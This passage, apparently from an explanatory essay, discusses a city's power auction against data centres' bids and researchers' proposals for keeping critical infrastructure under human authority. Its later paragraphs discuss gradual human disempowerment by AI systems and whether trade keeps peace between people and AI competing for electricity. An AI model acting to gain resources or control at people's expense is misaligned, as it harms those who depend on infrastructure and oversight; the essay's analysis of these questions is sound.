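A simulated grid would help the city find faults in its buying agent, but it would reveal this shortage only if the designers included the data centres' bids. Good test scores wouldn't prevent the shortage, because it could happen even if both agents were honest, careful and obedient. The city has to decide who gets priority before the auction begins.

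Researchers agree more about critical infrastructure, such as a city's power supply, than about agent economies in general. None of the following proposals would leave it entirely to agents. Xu wants people to retain authority over it, Hadfield and Koh suggest licences for agents that manage it, and Tomašev and colleagues would keep agent markets separate from it.

They still disagree about facts that researchers could investigate. A campus pilot could show whether agents that did well on a simulated grid also do well with real customers. Experiments could test whether the threat of losing a deposit changes an agent's behaviour. Salib and Goldstein's argument also depends on whether AI is limited by chips or by energy. If chips sit idle in data centres because there isn't enough electricity, people and AI systems are competing for the same electricity, and trade will do less to keep peace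 between them.

Better evidence wouldn't settle every disagreement. Reserving 200 more megawatt-hours for the city would take that power from data centres willing to pay $100 more per megawatt-hour, or $20,000 more in total. Someone who thinks power should go to the highest bidder would count that as a loss, while someone who puts homes and hospitals first would accept it. The city's lower bid may reflect a smaller budget rather than a less important need.

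People disagree similarly about control. Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if living standards don't fall, because people could no longer direct resources towards the future they want. Someone who cares only about living standards might accept that disempowerment. The interests of AI systems could matter too, if they have any. Salib and Goldstein leave that question open and base their case for letting AI systems own property on human safety, so even someone who gives AI no moral weight could agree with them.
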